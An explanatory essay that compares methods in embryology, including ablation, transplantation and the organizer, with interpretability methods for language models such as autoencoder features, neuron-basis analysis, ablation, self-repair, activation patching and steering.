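In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's features depend on its random starting weights. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

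Only 42 percent of features passed. Among nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from two different starting points shared 30 percent of their features. Many of the unshared features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way, but that researchers shouldn't treat its features as a full list of what the model uses.

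*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the disagreement look less serious. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. Their autoencoders were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller ones overlap more. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing unstable features did little harm to the copy or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

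As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. But each autoencoder divided that region differently, much as two surveyors might lay grids at different angles over the same field. The region may therefore be reproducible even if the individual features are not.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that a network has one true set of parts, and notes that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without calling any of them the only correct level. But those levels fit inside one another, and biologists can say how. Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same activations, describe the network at the same level yet yield different parts. The regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found are more like a biological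 level, because they recur across independent runs.

A good explanation of a feature doesn't show that training produced it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also produce features with plausible explanations. As with Malpighi's egg, a careful observer can see a structure clearly and still be wrong about where it came from.

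### The return to neurons

By late 2026 several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Cammarata went further and said the field had misread its own standard examples. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons. They later presented it as a case of superposition and said that neurons further on recovered the car feature. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons.

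Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes the apparent muddle to a neuron's job spreading to neighbouring ideas during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

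These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figures as a rough guide.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on such judgements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The model they studied sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which a second model used to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations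 with ones simulated from its description, and this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the probability of "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the inputs might call these unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer, though a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

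*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply by inneratom-ai on the forum LessWrong, repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number, to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many neurons for each token, even if every neuron had one clear job.

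Neurons have one clear advantage over autoencoder features, since everyone studying the same model starts with the same list of neurons. But a concept may still span more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

### Cell atlases and feature catalogues

The single-cell atlas is the modern form of the staged series. Biologists separate an embryo into cells or nuclei, attach a chemical barcode to the messenger RNA from each one, and sequence the RNA. This produces a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Software groups the rows with similar gene activity, and biologists name the groups. In 2024 Chengxiang Qiu and colleagues published an atlas of 12.4 million nuclei from 83 mouse embryos, collected at intervals of two to six hours from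 late gastrulation to birth. They named hundreds of cell types and found that the largest sudden changes in gene activity came within an hour of birth.

The closest equivalents to cell atlases for networks are public collections of autoencoder features, such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which anyone can browse on the website Neuronpedia. Both kinds of catalogue share the weakness that their categories depend on the analyst's settings. A biologist who tells the software to make finer groups gets more cell types, just as a larger autoencoder splits "bank" in two. But the rows that biologists group are cells, which existed before the software ran, while the entries in a feature catalogue are created by the autoencoder. A catalogue of neurons would be closer to a cell atlas in this respect.

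Biologists can recognize a group of cells as heart muscle because earlier work showed what heart muscle does and which genes it uses. Researchers who name a feature often have no such knowledge to check the name against and are guessing from a few dozen passages.

An atlas can show when a cell type first appears and which genes are active in it, but not whether those genes make the cell what it is. Qiu and colleagues therefore described the transcription factors they picked out as candidates. A feature catalogue likewise gives researchers candidates to silence or strengthen. Biderman and colleagues consider most interpretability research still descriptive, even when it identifies circuits, because it doesn't explain why those circuits developed.

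Absence is the hardest thing to establish from either kind of catalogue. An atlas may miss a rare cell type, but sequencing more cells makes this less likely. With autoencoders, however, Paulo and Belrose found that increasing the number of features reduced agreement between runs. They note that some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. Failing to find a feature for lying can't show this, because another autoencoder trained on the same model might have found one.

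## Removing a part to see what fails

Embryologists had rival explanations of the same folds, and description had not settled which was right. In the 1880s Wilhelm Roux, a former student of Haeckel, proposed testing such explanations by damaging embryos and watching what went wrong. He called the new field developmental mechanics. Ablation, which means removing or destroying a part, is still one of the main ways to study both embryos and trained networks, and people have often concluded too much from it.

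### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

Roux believed that the egg's nucleus held the instructions for the whole body, and that cell division split them up so that each cell received only the instructions for its own part. A frog egg's first division often falls along the midline of the future animal. If Roux was right, each of the first two cells should hold the instructions for one side. In 1888 he reported killing one of the two with a hot needle. The other developed into half an embryo.

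Three years later Hans Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins and expected the same result. He shook two-cell embryos to separate the cells. At first an isolated cell divided as though its partner were still there, producing a half-sphere of eight cells where a normal embryo has sixteen cells. By the first evening the half-sphere had about 200 cells and its edges were starting to bend together. The next morning Driesch found a small but complete ball swimming in the dish. He still expected it to form half a gut, but it formed a whole one and became a small, complete larva.

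Driesch and Roux had used different animals and performed different operations. Driesch separated his cells, whereas Roux, who wanted to know what one cell does alone, left the dead cell attached to the living one. Busby, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Experimental Embryology*, point out that dead cells left in place can affect the rest of an embryo differently from cells cut out of it. Thomas Hunt Morgan repeated Roux's operation and found that the surviving frog cell could form a whole embryo if he turned the egg over, which let its contents rearrange. In 1910 J. F. McClendon completely removed one of the two frog cells, and the other formed a whole embryo.

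The result also depends on the animal. Isolated cells from comb jellies, which are transparent sea animals, form partial larvae. In 1895 Driesch and Morgan cut away some of the cytoplasm, the material outside the nucleus, from one side of a comb jelly egg. The larvae had the same defects as those from isolated cells, although the nucleus was intact. So partial larvae don't show that cell division shares out the contents of the nucleus.

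### Driesch's argument that no machine could do this

Driesch spent much of the 1890s working on a mechanical explanation and ended by deciding that there couldn't be one. By a machine he meant any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that reliably produces a particular effect. In the form he gave it in 1907, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pieces of an early sea urchin embryo, cut almost anywhere, develop into whole larvae with normal proportions.
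2. If a machine produces the larva, every piece that makes a whole larva must contain the whole machine.
3. The pieces overlap and differ in size, so each bit of the embryo would have to serve as many different parts of many complete machines.
4. No machine stays whole when someone removes or rearranges its parts.
5. So no machine produces the larva. Outside influences and simple chemistry can't do it either, which leaves a non-physical organizing agent.

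Driesch called this agent entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. His opening claim about the pieces was somewhat too strong. The historian Frederick Churchill, in *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, describes how Driesch cut slightly older embryos across the middle. The lower half formed a gut, but the upper half sealed its wound and developed no further. Still, enough pieces formed whole larvae to give the argument some force.

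The argument wrongly assumes that cutting a machine always leaves it incomplete. A cut clock is incomplete because a clock has only one of each wheel. But cell division copies the full genome into nearly every cell of an embryo before anyone cuts it, so the separated parts still have the genome.

Cells must respond to their neighbours as well as carry a full genome, since cells with the same genes and no other information would all do the same thing. By Churchill's account, Driesch already believed in 1894 that every nucleus keeps the complete hereditary material and that a cell's fate depends on its position. He changed his mind largely because of the sea urchin gut. A normal gut has three sections in fixed proportions, and the smaller guts of embryos he had cut in half had the same sections in the same proportions. He could imagine signals from the two ends marking the boundaries, but not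 what would move the boundaries to the right places in a smaller gut. He objected that signals spreading independently from two fixed points would produce two ends of normal size and nothing in between.

Signals that affect each other can adjust a pattern to the size of the embryo. Busby and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed 30 percent of the cells of an early zebrafish embryo, and it still developed with normal proportions. A protein called Nodal causes cells at the embryo's edge to become mesoderm and endoderm. Where Nodal levels are high, cells also make Lefty, a protein that inhibits Nodal and spreads faster than Nodal does. In a smaller embryo, Lefty builds up sooner, so fewer cells become mesoderm. The experiment used zebrafish rather than sea urchins, but it shows that ordinary chemistry can make this adjustment.

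Driesch had argued by elimination, but his list of possible mechanisms left out the right one. Churchill suspects that Driesch missed it partly because he thought of the nucleus as an unstructured mixture of chemicals. The textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) contains a related mistake. It treats the fact that an embryo can be easily divided as a reason to doubt that each inheritable trait has its own unit of heredity. This reasoning would hold only if dividing the embryo also divided its hereditary material.

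Hans Spemann rejected entelechy but kept working on Driesch's problem. He and Hilde Mangold found the organizer by transplantation. According to *Vitalism, Holism, and Metaphorical Dynamics of Hans Spemann's "Organizer"* (Brandt, 2022), Spemann saw it as a way to open Driesch's speculations to experiment.

### Mutants with nothing visibly wrong

A century later biologists could remove a single gene, and they often saw no effect. Some of the best evidence on why comes from zebrafish, in which they can either mutate the gene itself or inject a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that attaches to the gene's messenger RNA and stops cells from making protein from it. The two methods often give different results. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes a case from blood vessel research in which embryos given the morpholino had severe defects, while mutants had working vessels and grew into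 fertile adults.

*Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that many such disagreements arise because morpholinos are toxic or affect genes other than their target. That explanation didn't fit the blood vessel case. Those effects should have harmed the mutants too, but the mutants resisted the morpholino, so something in them was making up for the lost gene.

In 2019 El-Brolosy and colleagues traced this kind of compensation to the destruction of faulty messenger RNA. When a mutation puts a stop signal too early in a gene's messenger RNA, cells destroy the faulty message, which leads to higher activity in related genes. When the researchers blocked this destruction, the related genes no longer became more active. Mutants that made no message at all also had worse defects than mutants that made a faulty one.

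*Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that a mutation in the zebrafish gene *appb* raised the activity of two related genes, and that the increase did not depend on how much of the protein was present. The trigger for this compensation is therefore not the loss of the gene's function. The same study found compensation in human nerve cells early in their development but not later, so removing a part can give different results at different stages of development.

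When another gene compensates for a missing one, removing both can expose the damage. In *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, zebrafish embryos with a mutated *bag3* gene had no heart or muscle defects, and neither did embryos given a morpholino against the related gene *bag2*. Mutants given the *bag2* morpholino had severe heart and muscle defects. A morpholino against *bag3* alone caused similar defects, so the usual amount of *bag2* activity isn't enough to replace *bag3*. The *bag3* mutants had no defects because *bag2* had become more active.

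Sometimes removing a part that matters shows no effect because the test is too easy. Busby and colleagues describe frog tissue treated with a drug that blocks Rho kinase, an enzyme that helps cells contract. The tissue lengthened normally when nothing resisted it, but failed to lengthen inside a gel. The drug had made the tissue weaker but also softer, so it could still change shape without resistance.

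### Why single removals can miss a backup

The simplest model of redundancy has two parts, *a* and *b*, and an output equal to whichever is larger:

*y* = max(*a*, *b*)

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1, and that removing a part sets it to 0.

| Parts removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | max(1, 1) = 1 |
| *a* | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| *b* | max(1, 0) = 1 |
| *a* and *b* | max(0, 0) = 0 |

Someone who removed the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both eliminates the output. If the output were *a* + *b* instead, removing either part would lower it by 1 and removing both would lower it by 2, so single removals would be enough to show what each part contributes.

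Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a general version of this for neural networks. A perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part if researchers measure only its activity, the effect of small changes to it, and the effect of removing it alone. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove something else first. Suppose the example also has a part *c* with no influence on *y*. Once *a* is gone, removing *b* lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing *c* still does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore rank parts by how much the effect of removing each one grows once a chosen set of parts is gone.

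Removing several parts together requires knowing beforehand which ones to remove, and trying every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. They form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and a behaviour may depend on more than three heads.

Neuroscientists have disabled two parts of the brain at once to work out how they depend on each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on the left and right halves of a mouse brain region that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. Each half can apparently maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

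### Ways of switching off part of a network

An embryologist can take a cell out of an embryo, but a researcher who removes a neuron from a language model has to choose a number to replace its activation, because later calculations use that value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many texts, and resampling uses its activation on some other text.

The choice can change the result, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had language models judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, gives no information about which statement the model is reading. For any replacement value, they calculate what they call a dose, which is equivalent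 to:

dose = (replacement − midpoint) ÷ (normal activation − midpoint)

At a dose of 1 the neuron behaves normally, at 0 its signal is gone, and at −1 the signal is reversed. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 4) ÷ (2 − 4) = 2, which doubles the correct signal. Setting the neuron to 0 therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the true statement and the right answer on the false one. Mean ablation removes the signal only if the neuron's average is 4. With resampling, the dose depends on which other text the researcher draws.

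Researchers also have to choose between measuring a head's direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the score of the right answer, which they can calculate because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the head and let everything after it respond. If a head adds 5 to the score, but later parts contribute 2 more once it is ablated, its direct effect is 5, its total effect is 3, and the difference of 2 is called self-repair.

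An attention head can be important even if its direct effect is small. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that adds little to the final score itself, but without which the induction head can't find the right word.

### Self-repair in language models

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, a later layer often partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, could encourage the network to develop backups, but the effect appeared even in models trained without dropout.

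Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They found that the rescaling step before the output could restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Some of the repair also came from neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

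The best-studied example is the task of working out who received something. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Gong and colleagues found that removing all three lowered the lead in score for "Mary" only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

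Gong and colleagues then tested whether their ranking could find these eight backups. It placed a backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that ablation activates dormant parts. In their view, some parts counteract a signal all the time, and ablation only stops them from doing so. In the example of the head that adds 5 to the score, a later part might always subtract 2 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, which makes it look as though another part has started compensating for the loss.

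Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the dose gradually. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, whereas a part that opposes the signal should respond in proportion at every dose. They fitted a straight line to each part's responses at three doses and used it to predict the responses at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of the response range. Across four models, 68 of 81 parts responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main signal while 16 reinforced it. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those parts, but it comes mostly from one true-or-false task, and the parts had been chosen for their links to words about truth.

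Gong and colleagues' own results partly fit this account, because the backups responded more strongly as the team removed more of the three main heads. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of change in the model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, the heads opposing them became almost inactive and the backups responded more strongly. Blocking only the direct route from the retrieval heads to the backups did not produce the same response. If the backups are reacting to a lost signal, some of that signal must reach them through other parts of the model.

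Whichever account is right, the compensation uses connections the model already had. Embryos can do more because their cells can divide, move and change which genes they use over several days.

### Removing transistors from a known design

Nobody has a complete explanation of embryos or language models against which to check what an ablation suggests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried the method on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which games would still start.

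Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling one of the rest affected one or two games, and in some cases stopped only *Donkey Kong*. These last transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add numbers, which any program might use, but a researcher who didn't know the design might have called them the *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors whose loss had no effect may matter to programs that Jonas and Kording didn't run.

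Researchers could disable each part of the chip exactly, with no wound and no noise, which no embryologist can do. The results still came nowhere near explaining how the chip works. But a chip is designed to run any program, so its parts are unlikely to specialize in one game. Removing genes one at a time taught biologists a great deal about flies, so the chip results don't establish how useful the method is for grown systems.

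### What a removal entitles anyone to say

If removing a part changes a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part under the conditions of the test and with the replacement used. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from knowing what the part does. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence one region of its brain, but recovers when they permanently destroy the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupted other circuits, so the immediate failure exaggerated how much the bird needed the region.

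To find out what a part does, a researcher has to propose a specific job for it and work out what else should happen if the proposal is right. For an induction head, silencing the earlier head should erase the trace of "Ada" at the position of "Lovelace", and the later head should then stop giving that position most of its attention. Putting the trace back, with the earlier head still silent, should restore the copying. This series of changes would fit far fewer other explanations than a general loss of performance would.

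If removing a part changes nothing, the system can manage without it in that test. Before calling the part irrelevant, researchers also need to run harder tests and remove likely substitutes, and even then they may miss a backup they didn't suspect.

By this standard, Roux could conclude only that a frog cell makes half an embryo when its dead partner stays attached and nobody turns the egg. His experiment didn't show what the cell would do alone. Driesch could conclude more, because Roux's theory predicted that a separated cell would fail to make a whole animal. One whole larva was therefore enough to show that, in sea urchins, the first division had not split the instructions between the two cells.

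## Moving a part to see what it can cause

Ablation shows whether a system needs a part. To find out what the part can cause, researchers have to put it somewhere it isn't normally found and see what happens. Embryologists did this by transplanting tissue, and interpretability researchers do it by copying or adding activations. In both fields, people have sometimes credited the inserted part with a response that the receiving system was ready to produce anyway.

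### A second body on a newt's flank

Spemann spent years moving small pieces of tissue between newt embryos at the start of gastrulation. Most pieces developed according to their new position, so future skin could become brain if he put it where the brain forms. Pieces from the upper lip of the blastopore, the opening through which cells move inside, behaved differently. When he put one in another embryo's future skin, a second neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord, formed beside it.

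Spemann saw this in 1916 but misread it, as Sander and Faessler (2001) recount in *Introducing the Spemann-Mangold organizer*. He accepted Roux's 1888 claim that the lip itself turns into the nervous system, so he assumed that the extra tube consisted of grafted cells. In 1919 the anatomist Hans Petersen apparently warned him that some of Spemann's own results contradicted this. Two years later Spemann proposed testing it by grafting the lip between two species with distinguishable cells and seeing which species the tube's cells came from.

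His doctoral student Hilde Mangold performed the experiment in 1921 and 1922. Spemann and Mangold (1924), in *Induction of Embryonic Primordia by Implantation of Organizers from a Different Species*, describe the usual procedure:

1. With a fine pipette, Mangold punched a small disc from just above the blastopore of a *Triton cristatus* embryo, whose cells have no pigment.
2. She exchanged it for a disc of future skin from a *Triton taeniatus* embryo, whose cells are pigmented.
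3. Over the next day the pale disc sank into the darker embryo and stretched into a strip.
4. Once a second neural tube had formed, she cut the embryo into thin sections and used the pigment to tell which cells came from the graft.

In the best-known case, numbered Um 132, a second set of organs formed along the host's left side. It included a neural tube, the beginnings of ears, somites, kidney ducts and a notochord, the rod that runs beneath the spinal cord, but lacked eyes and the front of the brain. The notochord came from the graft, since all its cells were pale. The somites contained cells from both graft and host, and the neural tube came from the host except for a pale strip in its floor. Host cells that would have become skin had formed a nervous system because of the tissue next to them.

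Mangold made 274 grafts, using four newt species. Sander and Faessler report that two in three of the embryos died early and about 15 percent, or roughly 41, survived long enough for her to examine in sections. At least 29 of these had neural tissue made by the host, and 13 of the 29 also had somites. Host-made neural tissue appeared in about 70 percent of the embryos Mangold could examine, but in only 11 percent of those she operated on. The 1924 paper describes six cases, which Spemann chose to illustrate its points.

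Spemann and Mangold called the grafted tissue an organizer, but wrote that the causes of the second body were "still completely in the dark". The graft might influence its neighbours throughout, or it might only start them moving inward, with everything else following from that movement.

### Dead tissue and a blue dye

In 1932 Spemann and three colleagues reported that an organizer still worked after they had killed it. This suggested that the signal was a chemical that someone might be able to purify. But *Continuity and change* (Gilbert, 2001) describes how the work that started the search for this chemical also undermined it. Dead gut, dead skin and boiled egg also induced neural tissue. Johannes Holtfreter found that parts of the embryo that induced nothing while alive could induce neural tissue after alcohol had killed them.

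Chemists tested substances by putting them against ectoderm and looking for neural tissue. Far too many produced it, including steroids, oleic acid, a protein and extracts of adult newts. Conrad Waddington and his colleagues then got the same result with compounds unlike anything in an embryo, and even the dye methylene blue produced neural tubes. Waddington and Dorothy Needham compared such substances to a burglar's skeleton key, so unlike the householder's own key that the burglar might as well have come in through a window.

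In 1939 Joseph Needham predicted that it might take another fifty years to identify the natural substances, and he was nearly right. Gilbert writes that from the late 1930s to the mid-1980s biologists regarded the problem as a graveyard. One reason was that embryos contain very little of the proteins involved and a lot of yolk, which interferes with purification. Another was that newt ectoderm could form neural tissue in response to so many things that a positive result was almost no help in identifying the normal signal. *Xenopus* ectoderm does not respond to these nonspecific inducers, so it provided a much stricter test.

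### A signal that blocks another signal

Once biologists could isolate the genes that the organizer uses, they found several proteins with the expected effects. Injecting the messenger RNA for one of them, noggin, restored a complete body axis in frog embryos that ultraviolet light had left without an organizer. Noggin protein also made ectoderm form neural tissue with no mesoderm present. Chordin and follistatin, which the organizer also makes, had related effects.

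These proteins make cells neural indirectly, by interfering with BMP4, which makes ectoderm become skin and belongs to a family of signals called bone morphogenetic proteins (BMPs). An earlier clue came in 1989, when three laboratories separated ectoderm into single cells and found that the cells began using neural genes without any inducer. Adding BMP4 prevented this. In 1994 Ali Hemmati-Brivanlou and Douglas Melton proposed, contrary to what biologists had assumed for seventy years, that ectoderm becomes neural unless something makes it skin.

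The default model may also explain the results of the 1930s. If newt ectoderm was already close to becoming neural, many kinds of chemical disturbance might have weakened the signals that normally prevent it. But this is a guess, since much of the evidence for the model came from *Xenopus*, which does not respond to the dye.

The "default" explanation also turned out to be too simple. *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo* (Dawid, 2004) describes growing evidence that fibroblast growth factor (FGF), another family of signals, prepares the ectoderm beforehand. In chick embryos, cells need an FGF signal and then signals from the organizer before BMP blockers can stabilize a neural fate. In *Xenopus*, part of the ectoderm makes chordin and noggin before the organizer forms. Removing this region produced headless embryos. When researchers grew it alone and prevented any mesoderm from forming, it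 still became neural tissue.

Embryologists call a tissue's readiness to respond to a signal in a particular way its competence. Competence depends on the tissue's age as well as its position. In 1907 Warren Lewis grafted the blastopore lip in frogs, but judging by the timing in newts, his embryos were already too old to respond.

### Instructive and permissive causes

An instructive cause determines which outcome occurs, while a permissive cause allows an outcome that the receiver was already prepared to produce. One way to tell them apart is to vary the cause and keep the receiver the same. Causes that lead to different outcomes are instructive, while very different causes that all lead to the same outcome are probably permissive. Methylene blue, boiled egg and dead gut all caused newt ectoderm to form neural tissue, so by this test they were permissive.

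Living organizers met the test for an instructive cause. *The impact of Spemann's concepts on molecular embryology* (Steinbeisser, 1996) describes experiments in which lips from early salamander gastrulas induced second heads, while lips from later ones induced tails, so the difference must have come from the graft. *On the nature and function of organizers* (Martinez Arias and Steventon, 2018) accordingly defines organizers as groups of cells that can instruct their neighbours to adopt specific states.

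The same protein can fit both descriptions, depending on the question. A BMP blocker is permissive if the question is whether ectoderm can make neural tissue, since it only removes an obstacle. But the amount of BMP that remains also affects which tissue forms. Gilbert reports that high levels lead to skin, low levels to neural crest (which forms between skin and nervous system) and very low levels to brain and spinal cord. Blocking BMP alone leads to a trunk, while a head also requires blocking a second signal, Wnt. What forms therefore depends partly on where the organizer releases each blocker and how much it releases.

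### Copying and adding activations

Activation patching is the closest thing in interpretability to Mangold's graft. A researcher runs a model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Take the earlier prompt about Mary and John, which ends "John gave a drink to". Changing that "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer instead of "Mary". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, and they measure how far "Mary" leads "John" in the model's scores. The effect of copying a part from the clean run into the corrupted one is

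normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 on the clean prompt and trails by 1 on the corrupted one, and copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run gives "Mary" a lead of 2. The effect is (2 − (−1)) ÷ (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. A result of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and 1 would mean it had the same effect as switching to the clean prompt. Hu and colleagues note that results can vary with how researchers corrupt the prompt and which score they use.

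Steering adds something to the activations instead of replacing them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which starts with two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers:

*v* = (average activations on the honest set) − (average activations on the dishonest set)

steered activations = *h* + *λv*

The researcher chooses the strength, *λ*. If one coordinate averages 5 on honest text and 3 on dishonest text, then *v* is 2 at that coordinate. Steering an honest passage with *λ* = 3 would raise a typical value there from 5 to 11, which may be higher than the model ever reaches without steering.

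*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues in which the same vector worked on some inputs but had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. This looks like a difference in competence, because the inserted vector stays the same while the state receiving it changes.

However, steering can also fail because of the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the same research and suggests that steering is reliable only when the two sets of examples separate cleanly in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that the right strength may vary between inputs. The behaviour doesn't change if steering is too weak, and if it is too strong, later layers receive activations unlike any in training.

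### States the network doesn't normally enter

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. The set of possible prompts is countable, so the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one point will almost never land exactly on another. They conclude that successful steering does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. But the proof concerns only exact matches, and a steered activation could be extremely close to one that a prompt produces and have the same consequences.

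Distance from natural states is therefore more informative. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how ordinary patching can create this distance. Suppose a model's natural states, described by two numbers, fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models, and all three produced states that differed from the natural ones.

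They call such a shift harmless if later layers don't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which the network doesn't use on natural inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown that a patch along a chosen direction can change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. The patch then seems to have altered a feature that the model uses, when it has not.

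A network with two internal numbers shows how this happens. The first tracks a concept and is −1 in the host run and 1 in the donor run, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is the network's output, which is always 0 on natural inputs.

| What the researcher copies from the donor | Change | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
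| Only the part along the diagonal | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the whole state doesn't change the output, because the network doesn't use the concept. Copying only the diagonal part does change it, so a researcher might conclude that the network stores the concept in the diagonal.

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this oddity into a general test. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest would move the output the other way. In the example, the rest of the difference is (1, −1), and patching it alone would lower the output by 1, cancelling the rise.

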